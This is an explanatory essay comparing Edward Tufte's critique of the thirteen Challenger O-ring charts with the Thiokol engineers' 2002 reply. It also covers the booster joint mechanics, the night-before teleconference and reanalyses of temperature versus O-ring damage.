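# Tufte's critique of the Challenger O-ring charts, the engineers' reply and the statistical reanalyses

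## The booster joint, the night before launch and the thirteen charts

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had argued by telephone against launching in the cold. They had faxed NASA thirteen pages of charts to support their case, but their managers overruled them.

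Teachers of statistics and graphic design have used the episode ever since. Tufte (1997), in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, argued that the charts obscured a link between cold and damage, and that a proper graph would have stopped the launch. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, replied that Tufte had misunderstood what the engineers knew and what they feared. Statisticians have also used the flight records to estimate the risk. These arguments all depend on how the joint worked and what the engineers sent to NASA.

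### How a field joint seals

Thiokol shipped each booster in four segments, which crews at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked. This left three field joints on each booster and six on each shuttle. At each joint, a steel tongue (the tang) on the upper segment slid into a slot (the clevis) on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and nearly 38 feet around, closed the gap between the tang and the clevis. The primary O-ring was nearer the burning propellant, and the secondary was its backup. Putty on the inside of the joint shielded both from the heat.

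The joint needs gas pressure as well as a tight fit to seal. At ignition the pressure pushes on the putty, the putty compresses the air ahead of it, and the air forces the primary O-ring across its groove and into the gap. This has to happen fast, because the same pressure bends the tang and clevis apart. Thiokol had expected the pressure to close the gap, but learned from a 1977 test that it widened the gap instead. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that the gap could widen by as much as 0.029 inch at the primary O-ring and 0.017 inch at the secondary. The widening is essentially complete 600 milliseconds after ignition. Ideally the pressure reaches the primary O-ring within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds. If the primary seals late or not at all, the secondary may also have lost contact with the metal by then.

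According to the commission, a squeezed O-ring at 75°F is five times more responsive in returning to its shape than one at 30°F. In the joint that failed, the gap before ignition averaged about 0.004 inch, so narrow that the ring pressed against all three walls of its groove. A warm ring would have sprung back and let gas in behind it to push it into place, but a cold ring stays flattened. In small-scale tests after the accident, rings in a 0.004-inch gap did not consistently seal without leaking until the temperature reached 55°F, while rings in a 0.020-inch gap mostly sealed even at 25°F. The effect of cold therefore depended on the fit of the particular joint. The routine leak check before flight made matters worse by pushing the primary O-ring to the upstream side of its groove, which a U.S. House committee called the "wrong" position in its account of the probable cause.

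Engineers found two kinds of damage on boosters recovered from the sea. Erosion is the burning away of O-ring material, and it can happen to a ring that has sealed properly if a jet of gas hits it through a hole in the putty. Blow-by is hot gas getting past a ring that has not sealed in time, and it leaves soot behind the ring. The two can occur together. Boisjoly told the commission that a ring loses material much faster when gas is streaming around it, and he described a race between the ring's erosion and its sealing.

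Flight 51-C, in January 1985, worried him most. The calculated temperature of its O-rings was 53°F. Gas got past the primary O-ring in two field joints and heated the secondary in one of them. The grease between the rings had turned jet black.

### The evening of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on the 27th because of high crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. In Utah, the Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling heard how cold the night would be and gathered Boisjoly and other engineers at about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. Ebeling then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at Kennedy, with a forecast low of 18°F. McDonald got newer figures from the launch centre of 22°F at about six in the morning and 26°F at launch time. He passed these on and asked the engineers for charts and a recommended launch temperature. He told the commission that he wanted the decision to be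 made by engineering, not program management.

After a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions that needed looking into. The main teleconference began at 8:45, with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida.

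Boisjoly explained why cold might slow the seal. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He knew only that the launch would be "away from goodness in the current data base". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. No test had shown that joints begin to fail at that temperature, and Lund later testified that Thiokol did not know how much lower it could go.

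George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not overrule it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying, because the joint would still have one effective seal. He also objected to a new temperature rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He later said he may have asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

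Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, had declined to recommend a launch that his engineers advised against. He now asked for five minutes off the line. Mulloy later denied that NASA had told the company to reconsider. Before Kilminster left the line, McDonald asked him to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for the launch, but McDonald spent the next half hour at Kennedy arguing for a delay.

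The discussion, meant to take five minutes, lasted about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but neither persuaded them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary O-ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not.

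Kilminster read out the new position at about 11 p.m., saying that the temperature effects were a concern but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried to prove that the motor would not work. NASA's top launch officials never heard about the objection.

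### What the thirteen charts contained

Tufte goes through the faxed pages in order. After a title page comes a typewritten table of past damage to field-joint O-rings, with columns for the depth, location and extent of erosion and for soot. The table has no temperatures and omits the most recent case, erosion on a flight two weeks earlier. The next page, which Boisjoly labelled Chart 2-1, sets out the danger of losing both seals. He had taken it unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington. According to the chart, the secondary O-ring can hold contact with the metal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but not once the joint has opened further. A pair of drawings shows the metal bending apart.

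Tufte's walk-through covers twelve of the thirteen pages. The missing one is presumably Boisjoly's handwritten Chart 2-2, which the commission reproduced. It is important because it links the cold to the danger. Boisjoly explained that lower temperatures harden the rubber, reduce the squeeze on the ring and thicken the grease, so the primary O-ring takes longer to seat. If it takes too long, the secondary may no longer be able to seal. On the page, he cites the soot from 51-C as evidence and makes the argument in words, with no graph and no estimate of how cold is too cold.

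Four further pages, which Tufte mentions but does not reproduce, held laboratory and small-scale test results. In testimony to the commission, Lovingood remembered the callers discussing data on the resilience of the rubber. Mulloy remembered them discussing two tests with cold gas at 30°F, in which a full-size section of O-ring in a scaled-down rig appeared to seal in time. If Mulloy remembered correctly, some of the laboratory evidence they discussed favoured launching, although the rig was not an actual joint.

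The remaining data pages hurt the engineers most. One, headed "Blow-By History", listed the two flights with soot in their field joints. These were NASA's 51-C and 61-A (October 1985), which Thiokol called SRM 15 and SRM 22, for "solid rocket motor". Another page gave a history of O-ring temperatures. It covered four motors tested on the ground, the forecast for Challenger, and only two flights: 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. The last two pages gave the conclusions and the recommendation of 53°F.

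Anyone who put the blow-by page beside the temperature page could see soot at 53°F and soot at 75°F. One engineer on the call, quoted by Tufte, said, "We had blow-by on the hottest motor and on the coldest motor." But the 75°F motor, from flight 61-A, was the hottest only of the two on the page. Six earlier shuttle flights had warmer joints. Five of them had shown no soot in a field joint, and the sixth could not be inspected because its boosters were lost at sea.

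Boisjoly answered that the two cases differed greatly in degree. On 51-C, the colder flight, the blackened grease was darker and ran through arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the joints, compared with 30 and 40 degrees on 61-A. Flight 51-C also had erosion in its field joints, while 61-A had none. He was right about the difference, but comparing two flights could not establish a trend, and his opponents needed only a reason to doubt the one he claimed.

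### The seven-point plot

In many classroom versions of the story, the engineers and managers instead look at a graph of the seven flights with field-joint damage that plots the number of incidents against temperature. The points show no obvious pattern. The lesson in these versions is that the group missed the effect of cold because it left out the flights without damage.

Nobody showed that graph on 27 January, and it is not among the thirteen charts. Tufte says two members of the commission's staff, the executive director and a lawyer, drew it after the accident to simulate the poor reasoning of that night. He says textbooks took the mistaken belief that it was shown from the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, whose 1989 paper on the shuttle's risk gives the plot a central role in the launch decision.

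The error is easy to make from the commission's own report, which prints the graph without saying when it was drawn, beside a sentence stating that "the managers compared as a function of temperature" the flights with damage. The charts don't support that statement, because they give temperatures for two flights, not seven. The general lesson about leaving out undamaged flights still holds, but the actual discussion used much less evidence than the textbook version suggests.

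### Which temperature?

Accounts of the launch give temperatures from below 20°F to 36°F, often without specifying whether these are for the air or the O-rings. The two can differ substantially. Robison and colleagues point out that on 51-C the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, while the O-rings were still at a calculated 53°F.

| Quantity | °F | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Air at 9:38 a.m., forecast | 26 | McDonald's testimony to the commission |
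| "Forecasted temperatures" for the launch | 26–29 | Tufte |
| Air at the actual launch, 11:38 a.m. | 36 | Commission |
| Coldest point of the failed joint at launch | 28 ± 5 | Commission |
| Opposite, sunlit side of the same booster | about 50 | Commission |
| Joint temperature for Challenger in the table of O-ring damage | 31 | Commission |

The range of 26–29°F is the hardest figure to interpret. Robison and colleagues treat it as air temperature, but Tufte plots it on an axis of joint temperatures, and his note on the Thiokol temperature page describes the Challenger figures there as forecasts for the O-rings. McDonald's testimony supports only the 26°F figure as an air forecast. The range most likely combines an air forecast of 26°F with a slightly higher forecast for the rubber, though the testimony does not settle the question.

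Tufte also writes that the air was in the low 30s at launch and the O-rings were below 20°F. But the commission put the air at 36°F and the coldest part of the failed joint at no lower than about 23°F.

Later statistical work estimates the risk at 31°F, the joint temperature that the commission's table lists for Challenger. This single figure is a simplification, because the joint was near freezing on one side and about 50°F on the other. But the table also gives joint temperatures for the earlier flights, so 31°F is a better basis for comparison with them than any air temperature.

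## Tufte's case that the charts hid the link between cold and damage

Edward Tufte, who taught statistics and information design at Yale, treats the thirteen charts as a failed argument about cause and effect. The engineers believed that cold kept the O-rings from sealing. Tufte considers "Compared with what?" the basic question of statistics, and in his view describing damage, however carefully, is not enough to support a claim like theirs. They also had to show how damage varied with temperature, using data from launches without damage as well as those with it.

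Tufte's example of someone who got this right is John Snow, the doctor who linked London's 1854 cholera epidemic to the Broad Street water pump by mapping the deaths around it. Snow also looked into people who had escaped the disease, such as the men at a nearby brewery, who drank malt liquor and never used the pump.

Tufte applies the same standard to Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission whom he admires. At a public hearing, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, dropped it in ice water, and showed that it did not spring back when he released it. The demonstration made the front page of the New York Times. Tufte objects that Feynman used only one clamp and one glass, so nobody watching could tell whether the cold, the water or the clamp had made the rubber lose its spring. A proper experiment needed a second piece of rubber in a glass of warmer water.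 Feynman knew this, and told the hearing that afternoon that "this is not the way to do such experiments". He was still right about the rubber, and Tufte thinks the Thiokol engineers were in much the same position, with a correct conclusion but no comparison to support it.

### What the charts left out

Some of Tufte's complaints are about presentation. The charts do not name the people who prepared them, so a reader at NASA could not tell whom to ask or how far to trust them. The page on past damage identifies the same rocket in three ways, by NASA's number, Thiokol's number and a launch date handwritten in the margin. It also splits the damage into six kinds of description and gives no overall measure for ranking the flights by severity.

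His more serious complaints are about the data the charts left out. The charts gave launch temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, omitting 92% of the temperatures, and they did not show the flights without damage.

The engineers' damage table left out the recent erosion on flight 61-C, which would have helped their case. The joint temperature on that flight was 58°F, the third-coldest of the 24, and Tufte says the data appear to have been available before the teleconference.

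Tufte also thinks the engineers emphasized the wrong kind of damage. Their page on blow-by made it easy to compare 51-C with 61-A, which weakened their case. Erosion was more common. Of the six flights that Tufte counts as having erosion, two were at 70°F, which didn't fit the link with cold, but the other four were all at 63°F or below.

The recommended limit of 53°F rested on a single flight, 51-C. Tufte accepts that the engineers were right to oppose a launch at 29°F, but he calls the 53°F limit crude. Flight 51-C was an odd choice for a safe minimum, since it had more erosion than any other flight. Tufte quotes Feynman's point that the O-rings were never designed to erode, so erosion was a warning and could not be evidence of safety. Tufte slightly overstates the damage when he writes that the secondary O-rings also eroded, since his own table records only that they were heated.

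Tufte was not the first to examine the charts in this way. He quotes a count from Lighthall's *Launching the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1991), in which six of the thirteen charts had no tabulated data on temperature, blow-by or damage and were mostly outlines of the engineers' arguments. Six of the other seven had data on temperature or on damage, but did not relate the two. Lighthall, who worked in the education department at the University of Chicago, put most of the blame on how universities train engineers, because people on both sides of the debate had failed to ask how temperature and damage varied together. Tufte is harsher, writing that the people who made the charts "didn't quite know what they were doing".

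### The table and the scatterplot

As a remedy, Tufte first lists all 24 flights in a table, ordered by joint temperature from coldest to warmest. He gives each flight a damage index, which adds up its incidents of erosion, heating and blow-by, weighted by severity. The version below groups neighbouring flights that had no damage.

| Joint temperature (°F) | Flight | Erosion incidents | Blow-by incidents | Damage index |
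|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 51-C | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 57 | 41-B | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 58 | 61-C | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 63 | 41-C | 1 (heating only) | 0 | 2 |
| 66–69 | Six flights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | STS-2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 70 | 41-D | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 70–73 | Four flights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 61-A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 75–79 | Five flights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | STS-4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 81 | 51-F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

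All four flights below 66°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose O-rings NASA recovered. (The commission gives the second figure as three out of twenty, because it includes the flight whose boosters sank.)

Including the undamaged flights reveals the link between cold and damage. Of the seven damaged flights, four were cold and three were warm, but all 16 flights known to be undamaged were at 66°F or above. Across these 23 flights, the rate of damage is 100% in the colder group and about 16% in the warmer one.

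Tufte's count of cold launches with damage depends on one borderline case. He writes that every launch below 66°F damaged the O-rings, but his note on the 63°F flight says that they "showed signs of heating, but no damage". The commission also counted excessive heating as thermal distress, so he was following an established definition. If heating alone didn't count, three of the four colder flights would still have damage, a far higher rate than for the warmer flights.

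Flight 51-C scores 11 on Tufte's damage index and 61-A scores 4, which corrects the impression that the two were equivalent. Tufte does not publish the weights, and no fixed score for each type of incident reproduces his totals. Four flights each score 4 for a single case of erosion, and 61-A scores 4 for two cases of blow-by. At those rates 51-C would score at least 16. Tufte presumably judged the severity of each incident separately, but readers cannot check how he did so.

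The table supports the claim that damage was more common in the cold, but the evidence that it was also more severe comes almost entirely from 51-C, the flight the engineers were already relying on. The other cold flights score 4, 4 and 2 on the index, no worse than the three warm flights with damage, which score 4 each.

Tufte then plots the same data with joint temperature along the bottom and the damage index up the side. He starts the temperature axis at 25°F and marks the range forecast for Challenger, 26–29°F. A graph of past flights alone would normally start at about 50°F, just below the coldest of them. Tufte's graph has a 24-degree gap between the top of the forecast range and the coldest earlier flight, while all the earlier flights span only 28 degrees. The coolest flight without damage was at 66°F, 37 degrees warmer than the top of the forecast.

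He also expresses the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. The 24 joint temperatures average 70°F, with a standard deviation of about 7.2 degrees. A launch at 29°F would be 41 degrees, or 5.7 standard deviations, below the average. Flight 51-C, the coldest previous launch, was only about 2.4 standard deviations below. At the commission's figure of 31°F, the gap would be 5.4 standard deviations.

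The figure of 5.7 describes how unusual the temperature was, not how dangerous it was. The calculation uses no damage data and would give the same result if every O-ring had come back in perfect condition. It does show that anyone predicting how the joints would behave at 29°F, whether they expected damage or not, had to extrapolate far beyond the flight record.

### The diagram with 48 rockets

People often confuse the thirteen charts with another graphic, which shows 48 little rockets, two for each of the 24 flights, with O-ring damage marked in codes and temperatures printed sideways. Thiokol prepared it for the presidential commission after the accident, so its faults cannot explain the decision to launch.

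In *The Challenger*, the software designer Bruce Tognazzini, writing as Tog, mistakenly says that the people who launched the shuttle relied on these pictures of rockets for their most critical information and learned nothing from them. The mistake is understandable, because Tufte discusses the diagram at length in the same chapter and it illustrates his point more vividly than the real charts do.

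Unlike those charts, the diagram includes the temperature and damage record of every flight, although it wrongly marks the boosters lost at sea as undamaged. But a viewer can hardly see the link between temperature and damage. The key to the damage codes was on a separate slide, which showed test motors, so it was no longer on screen when the 48 rockets appeared. The shading in the key does not get steadily darker as the damage gets worse. Above all, the rockets are in order of launch date, which scatters the cold flights across the page. That order would help show whether the damage was increasing over time, which Tufte considers a reasonable question.

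Tufte redraws the diagram with the rockets in order of temperature, which moves most of the damage to the cold end. He then spaces them to scale by temperature and adds a pair of rockets at 29°F for Challenger. He still recommends replacing the diagram with a plain scatterplot or an ordered table, since either would show the link between cold and damage better. The episode adds something to his case, because Thiokol's chart obscured that link even though the company had the temperatures for all 24 flights.

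### Analysis, persuasion and the decision to launch

Tufte claims that the charts were poor analysis, that they were poor persuasion, and that a correct plot would have prevented the launch. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

The claim about analysis has the best support, and official investigators had made it long before Tufte did. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that a careful study of the flight history would have revealed the correlation between damage and low temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) likewise blamed the launch on "a faulty engineering analysis" of how the joint sealed.

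Both investigations traced the problem to well before the night of the teleconference. In February 1985, after 51-C, Thiokol prepared an 18-page briefing which concluded that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, but that the condition was acceptable. The commission found that this material had been cut to one page by the time it reached NASA's top-level flight review, and that the review's report did not mention temperature. NASA and Thiokol then had almost a year to compare the flights. The House committee thought the fundamental problem was several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at both organizations, which puts much less weight on the thirteen pages of charts Thiokol prepared in a few hours.

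There is also good evidence that the charts failed to persuade. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager, later testified that during the break in the call the managers discussed "the fact that we couldn't show direct correlation" with O-ring temperature. A table of all 24 flights would have directly addressed that problem.

Tufte credits the engineers with the right conclusion about the danger and the correct theory, but says that although they were thinking causally, they "were not displaying causally". He also points out that this was Thiokol's only recommendation against a launch in 12 years, which might have influenced NASA even without a good graph.

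Tufte also makes a much stronger claim, that with the correct scatterplot or table, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". He acknowledges the pressures to launch, including an unrealistic flight schedule, Thiokol's dependence on NASA as a major client, and the possibility that the teacher on board, Christa McAuliffe, would talk to President Reagan during his State of the Union address that night. But NASA had delayed many earlier flights for good reasons, and he argues that credible evidence would have outweighed these pressures.

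The record of the teleconference offers some support for this argument that Tufte does not use. George Hardy had said that he would not overrule Thiokol, so a graph that kept four Thiokol managers from changing their minds might have been enough, even without convincing everyone at NASA.

Still, this is a guess about how particular people would have behaved under pressure, and the flight data cannot confirm it. The managers might have seen the pattern and decided that the secondary O-ring would protect the joint anyway. Tog says, without even a hint of doubt, that passing Tufte's graph up the line "would have saved the astronauts". Both versions assume that the engineers could have drawn the graph that evening. Robison and colleagues, including Boisjoly, say that the engineers lacked the temperature data to draw it.

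## The engineers' reply: missing temperatures and a different danger

*Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young, 2002) rejects the assumption that the engineers could have drawn Tufte's graph. The paper grew out of a course on Challenger at the Rochester Institute of Technology, where Robison taught applied ethics. David Hoeker and Stefan Young took the course as first-year engineering students. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and much of the evidence comes from him.

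The paper argues that Tufte assumed the engineers had temperature data they did not have, misunderstood the danger they feared, and plotted air temperatures as if they were O-ring temperatures.

### The missing temperatures

According to the paper, the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985 Boisjoly listed the information they might need to explain the damage, including the air temperature at each launch. They received none of it.

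The paper cites no document for this request, and Boisjoly's earlier accounts do not mention launch temperatures. He told the commission in 1986 that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get "resilience data", which would have come from a laboratory. In *Telecon Meeting*, his own account of the evening, he writes only that he had been trying to get more data since October. The September list may well have existed, but the evidence for it is Boisjoly's word.

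Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because a booster warms and cools slowly. To calculate the temperature of its O-rings, the engineers needed to know the weather during its time on the pad. A graph of air temperatures would have put 51-C, the flight with the worst damage, at a mild 64°F.

The engineers probably did not have time that night to calculate O-ring temperatures for 22 more flights, each with its own weather history. Boisjoly says the groups preparing the charts had less than an hour. Thiokol could work quickly once it had the weather, and its engineers turned that afternoon's forecast into O-ring temperatures for Challenger in time for the teleconference. NASA kept records of launch weather, and its report on an April 1985 flight, *Atmospheric Environment for Space Shuttle (STS-51B) Launch*, includes a table of atmospheric observations for shuttle flights. But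 that table may not have been ready by January 1986. The equivalent report on Challenger, *Atmospheric Environment for Space Shuttle (STS-51L) Launch* (Jasper, Johnson and colleagues, 1986), came out almost eleven months after the accident.

The engineers could still have asked NASA for the temperatures, which is the best reply available to Tufte's side. Boisjoly told the others on the call that he had been trying to get more data, and he remembered his general manager giving him a scolding look for it. But his accounts don't mention anyone asking that evening for past launch temperatures or proposing to wait until someone found them. A damage table with an empty temperature column would have shown everyone on the call that they did not know whether the cold flights had suffered more damage.

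The missing data are a weaker excuse for the year before the launch. Robison and colleagues write that calculating the O-ring temperature for every flight was not worth the time when nobody thought temperature mattered. But Thiokol had told NASA in February 1985 that cold made blow-by more likely, and Thompson began testing how cold affected the rubber later that month. According to the commission, Thiokol gave Marshall a presentation on O-ring erosion in September, the month of Boisjoly's list, that did not mention temperature.

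The paper says nine successful launches followed the first case of erosion in 1981, and it lists seven troubled flights before Challenger. The list omits 41-B and 41-C, although the commission counted both as having damage in their field joints. They launched at 57°F and 63°F, which made them two of the four coldest flights. The paper argues that the damage seemed random because it appeared in different joints and at different places around them. It looks less random with respect to temperature once those two flights are included.

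The engineers suspected other causes of the O-ring damage. In early 1984 NASA raised the air pressure used in the leak check on field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which could blow holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in a field joint, but more than half of the later ones did. The putty had also changed, and according to the paper, the engineers asked for tests of it but never got approval.

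### Blow-by and cold rubber

The paper is more convincing about what the engineers feared. Thiokol had calculated that a ring which seals properly could lose at most 0.090 inch to erosion, and tests showed that it would still hold with more than that missing. This margin did not apply to a ring that never sealed. On flight 51-B, in April 1985, the primary O-ring in a nozzle joint, at the base of the booster, never sealed. It lost 0.171 inch, and the gas also eroded the secondary. (The paper mistakenly assigns this event to 61-A.)

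Unlike a nozzle joint, a field joint had no dependable secondary seal. On 31 July Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. If it failed, he wrote, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order—loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem.

Flight 51-C had already shown that gas could get past the primary O-ring in a field joint. Chemical analysis of the blackened grease from that flight found traces of both putty and O-ring. The soot on 61-A was fainter and less extensive, so the engineers concluded that much more gas had escaped on 51-C, the colder flight. They also concluded that the primary O-ring could fail to seal in time even at 75°F.

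Thompson had tested the effect of cold directly in early 1985. He put a piece of O-ring in a groove cut into a flat plate, squeezed it by 0.040 inch with a second plate, and brought the assembly to a set temperature. He then moved the plates 0.030 inch apart, slightly slower than a joint opens in flight. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, four times as long as a joint takes to open. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

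Robison and colleagues take this as proof that the O-rings could not seal properly even in warm weather. That goes too far, since most flights at around 75°F had no blow-by in their field joints. The plate test measured only how well the rubber sprang back, whereas in a real joint gas pressure also pushes the ring into place. The commission says the test was meant to find out how well the secondary O-ring could back up the primary as the joint opened. The result at 50°F gave cause for alarm about the secondary, but it could not show how often the primary would fail.

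Thompson's test was also the kind of controlled comparison that Tufte says Feynman should have made. According to Boisjoly, the pages sent to NASA included a table of preliminary resilience results and another showing how the rubber hardened in the cold. Tufte's complaint that the engineers did not display cause and effect is therefore fair for the flight data but less so for the laboratory data.

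The people on the call also had other evidence, which supported launching. Boisjoly reproduces the figures from the temperature page, and the table below combines them with what the engineers found in the field joints.

| Motor | Air (°F) | O-rings (°F) | Blow-by in field joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground test DM-4 | 36 | 47 | None |
| Ground test QM-3 | 40 | 48 | None |
| Ground test QM-4 | 48 | 51 | None |
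| Ground test DM-2 | 45 | 52 | None |
| Flight 51-C | 64 | 53 | Black, arcs of 80° and 110° |
| Flight 61-A | 78 | 75 | Grey, arcs of 30° and 40° |
| Challenger (forecast) | 26 | 27–29 | – |

All four test motors were colder than 51-C, yet their joints sealed. Tufte dismisses these tests because the motors never underwent the stress of a real flight. Robison and colleagues answer that a ground firing is harsher because the motor lies on its side, sags out of round, and bounces against its straps for two minutes. If they are right, the tests are stronger evidence that cold joints are safe, which weakens the engineers' case.

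Boisjoly gives a better reason to discount the test firings. Workers had repaired holes in the putty beforehand, so hot gas was less likely to reach the O-rings. Thiokol had assumed that such holes came from assembling the motors on their sides, and learned only in 1985 that upright assembly could cause them too. The pages sent to NASA did mention the repacked putty. Boisjoly also rejects the two cold-gas tests at 30°F, because the test rig was a solid block of metal that could not bend apart as a joint does.

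The authors want Tufte's vertical axis to show blow-by instead of damage in general. That would have weakened the graph, because the three other cold flights had no blow-by in their field joints. Measuring the length of the soot marks would make 51-C look worse than 61-A, but the trend would still depend on one flight. Tufte's index counts erosion as well as blow-by, so it also includes damage from the other cold flights. This makes it the better measure for showing a pattern, although the engineers gave the better account of how the joint might fail.

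The paper also says the engineers were not arguing that cold caused the damage, only that the launch was too far outside their experience. Boisjoly's testimony contradicts this. He told the commission he had argued during the call that 51-C was "telling us that lower temperature was a factor". This was a causal claim, so it was reasonable for Tufte to ask what evidence the engineers had shown for it.

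### Air or O-ring temperatures?

Robison and colleagues say that only Tufte's figures for 51-C and 61-A are O-ring temperatures, and that all the others are air temperatures. They give no source for this. The commission labeled the axis of its plot "Calculated Joint Temperature" and referred to the flights' "O-ring temperatures" in its text. Tufte cites the commission's appendices and a later review by a National Research Council committee. The commission's labels support Tufte, although he does not explain how the temperatures for the earlier flights were calculated.

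The paper is right that Tufte is sometimes careless about the difference between air and O-ring temperatures. He says 61-A launched on a warm day at 75°F, but that was the O-ring temperature, and the air was 78°F. Boisjoly's copy of the temperature page also shows that the 26–29°F forecast for Challenger combined two forecasts. The air forecast was 26°F, and the O-ring forecast was 29°F in a 10 mph wind and 27°F in a 25 mph wind. Tufte's band therefore starts one degree too low for an axis of joint temperatures, which makes no practical difference. The paper makes a larger mistake of the same kind when it gives 29°F as the air forecast.

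### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

NASA had known about the O-ring damage for months and had kept flying. On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring erosion to date. Robison and colleagues say that the engineers argued then for stopping all flights until the joint was fixed, and lost. On the night before the launch, the engineers therefore felt able to object only to the cold, and their flight experience went no lower than 53°F. This helps explain why they chose that temperature as the limit, which Tufte calls crude.

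The official record of the August briefing is different. The briefing's recommendations called it "safe to continue flying existing design" if the joints passed certain checks. Robert Ebeling told the commission he had thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the problem, but had said so "not to the right people". NASA may never have heard a proposal to ground the shuttle, but its leaders had seen a detailed account of the damage and accepted it. In January, engineers with a graph would still have had to persuade people who were used to damaged O-rings, though the graph would have shown them something new about temperature.

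The engineers also believed NASA had reversed the burden of proof. One of Boisjoly's colleagues said they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Others disagreed. Brian Russell of Thiokol, quoted in Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), thought the call was very much like an ordinary flight readiness review. Hardy testified that the discussion was not unusual, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

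If the engineers did have to prove that the joints would fail, no graph of past flights could have done it. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at a hearing that five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Tufte's graph could show that the risk was high, but that would have been enough only for people willing to stop a launch because of a risk.

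The managers' behaviour is evidence for both sides. Thiokol first recommended against launching, so the charts, despite their faults, had persuaded the managers until NASA objected. Boisjoly says that when he and Thompson tried again during the break, the managers gave them cold stares and would not discuss the evidence. Managers in that mood might have ignored a graph too. But Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering facts, and Lund said that NASA's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. If so, he might have listened to new evidence.

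At Kennedy, McDonald made an argument that did not depend on flight history. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a launch below that. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold, but he did not change Mulloy's mind.

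Tufte's graph does not show that the launch would kill the crew, although Tog, in AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design*, imagines it changing the engineers' message from "out of the field database" to "you will kill everyone aboard". Every flight on the graph returned safely, including those with damaged O-rings, and the managers justified launching by arguing that the joints could survive damage. To see the danger, they also had to accept Boisjoly's argument that a cold ring might not seal at all.

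Better communication might have stopped the launch without any graph. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously against launching. The commission thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts, including the engineers' continued opposition.

Nobody can test whether a different chart would have changed the decision that evening. Gleicher (2017), in *On the Challenger Disaster*, written for a university course, says more generally that such a historical argument cannot account for all the other factors. The data-visualization designers Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg say that people who redesign a chart after the event already know the answer. Tufte knew which of many possible causes to put on his horizontal axis. Robison and colleagues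 accuse him of taking "a God's eye view" and say that a fair critic must keep to what the engineers knew or ought to have known.

This objection is stronger for 1985, when engineers seriously suspected the putty and leak checks, than for the night before the launch. By then the forecast had made temperature the main issue, and the engineers had already argued that the cold was dangerous. Tufte could therefore ask how the earlier cold flights had gone without relying on hindsight.

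Tufte seems never to have published a reply. A later printing of his booklet, which lists his 2006 book *Beautiful Evidence*, still says that the correct graph would have stopped the launch, and its discussion of Challenger does not mention the engineers' paper.

### Were the engineers to blame?

Robison and colleagues see Tufte's critique as a moral accusation. To them, blame depends on whether people were competent, whether they acted freely, and what they knew or could and should have known. They say Tufte made the engineers look incompetent by wrongly assuming they had all the data. Tufte does not explicitly hold the engineers responsible for the deaths, and he says that "those who decided to launch" got it wrong. But he accuses the people who made the charts of a "scandalous discrepancy" between their task and their graphics, so Robison and colleagues had reason to read him as blaming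 the engineers.

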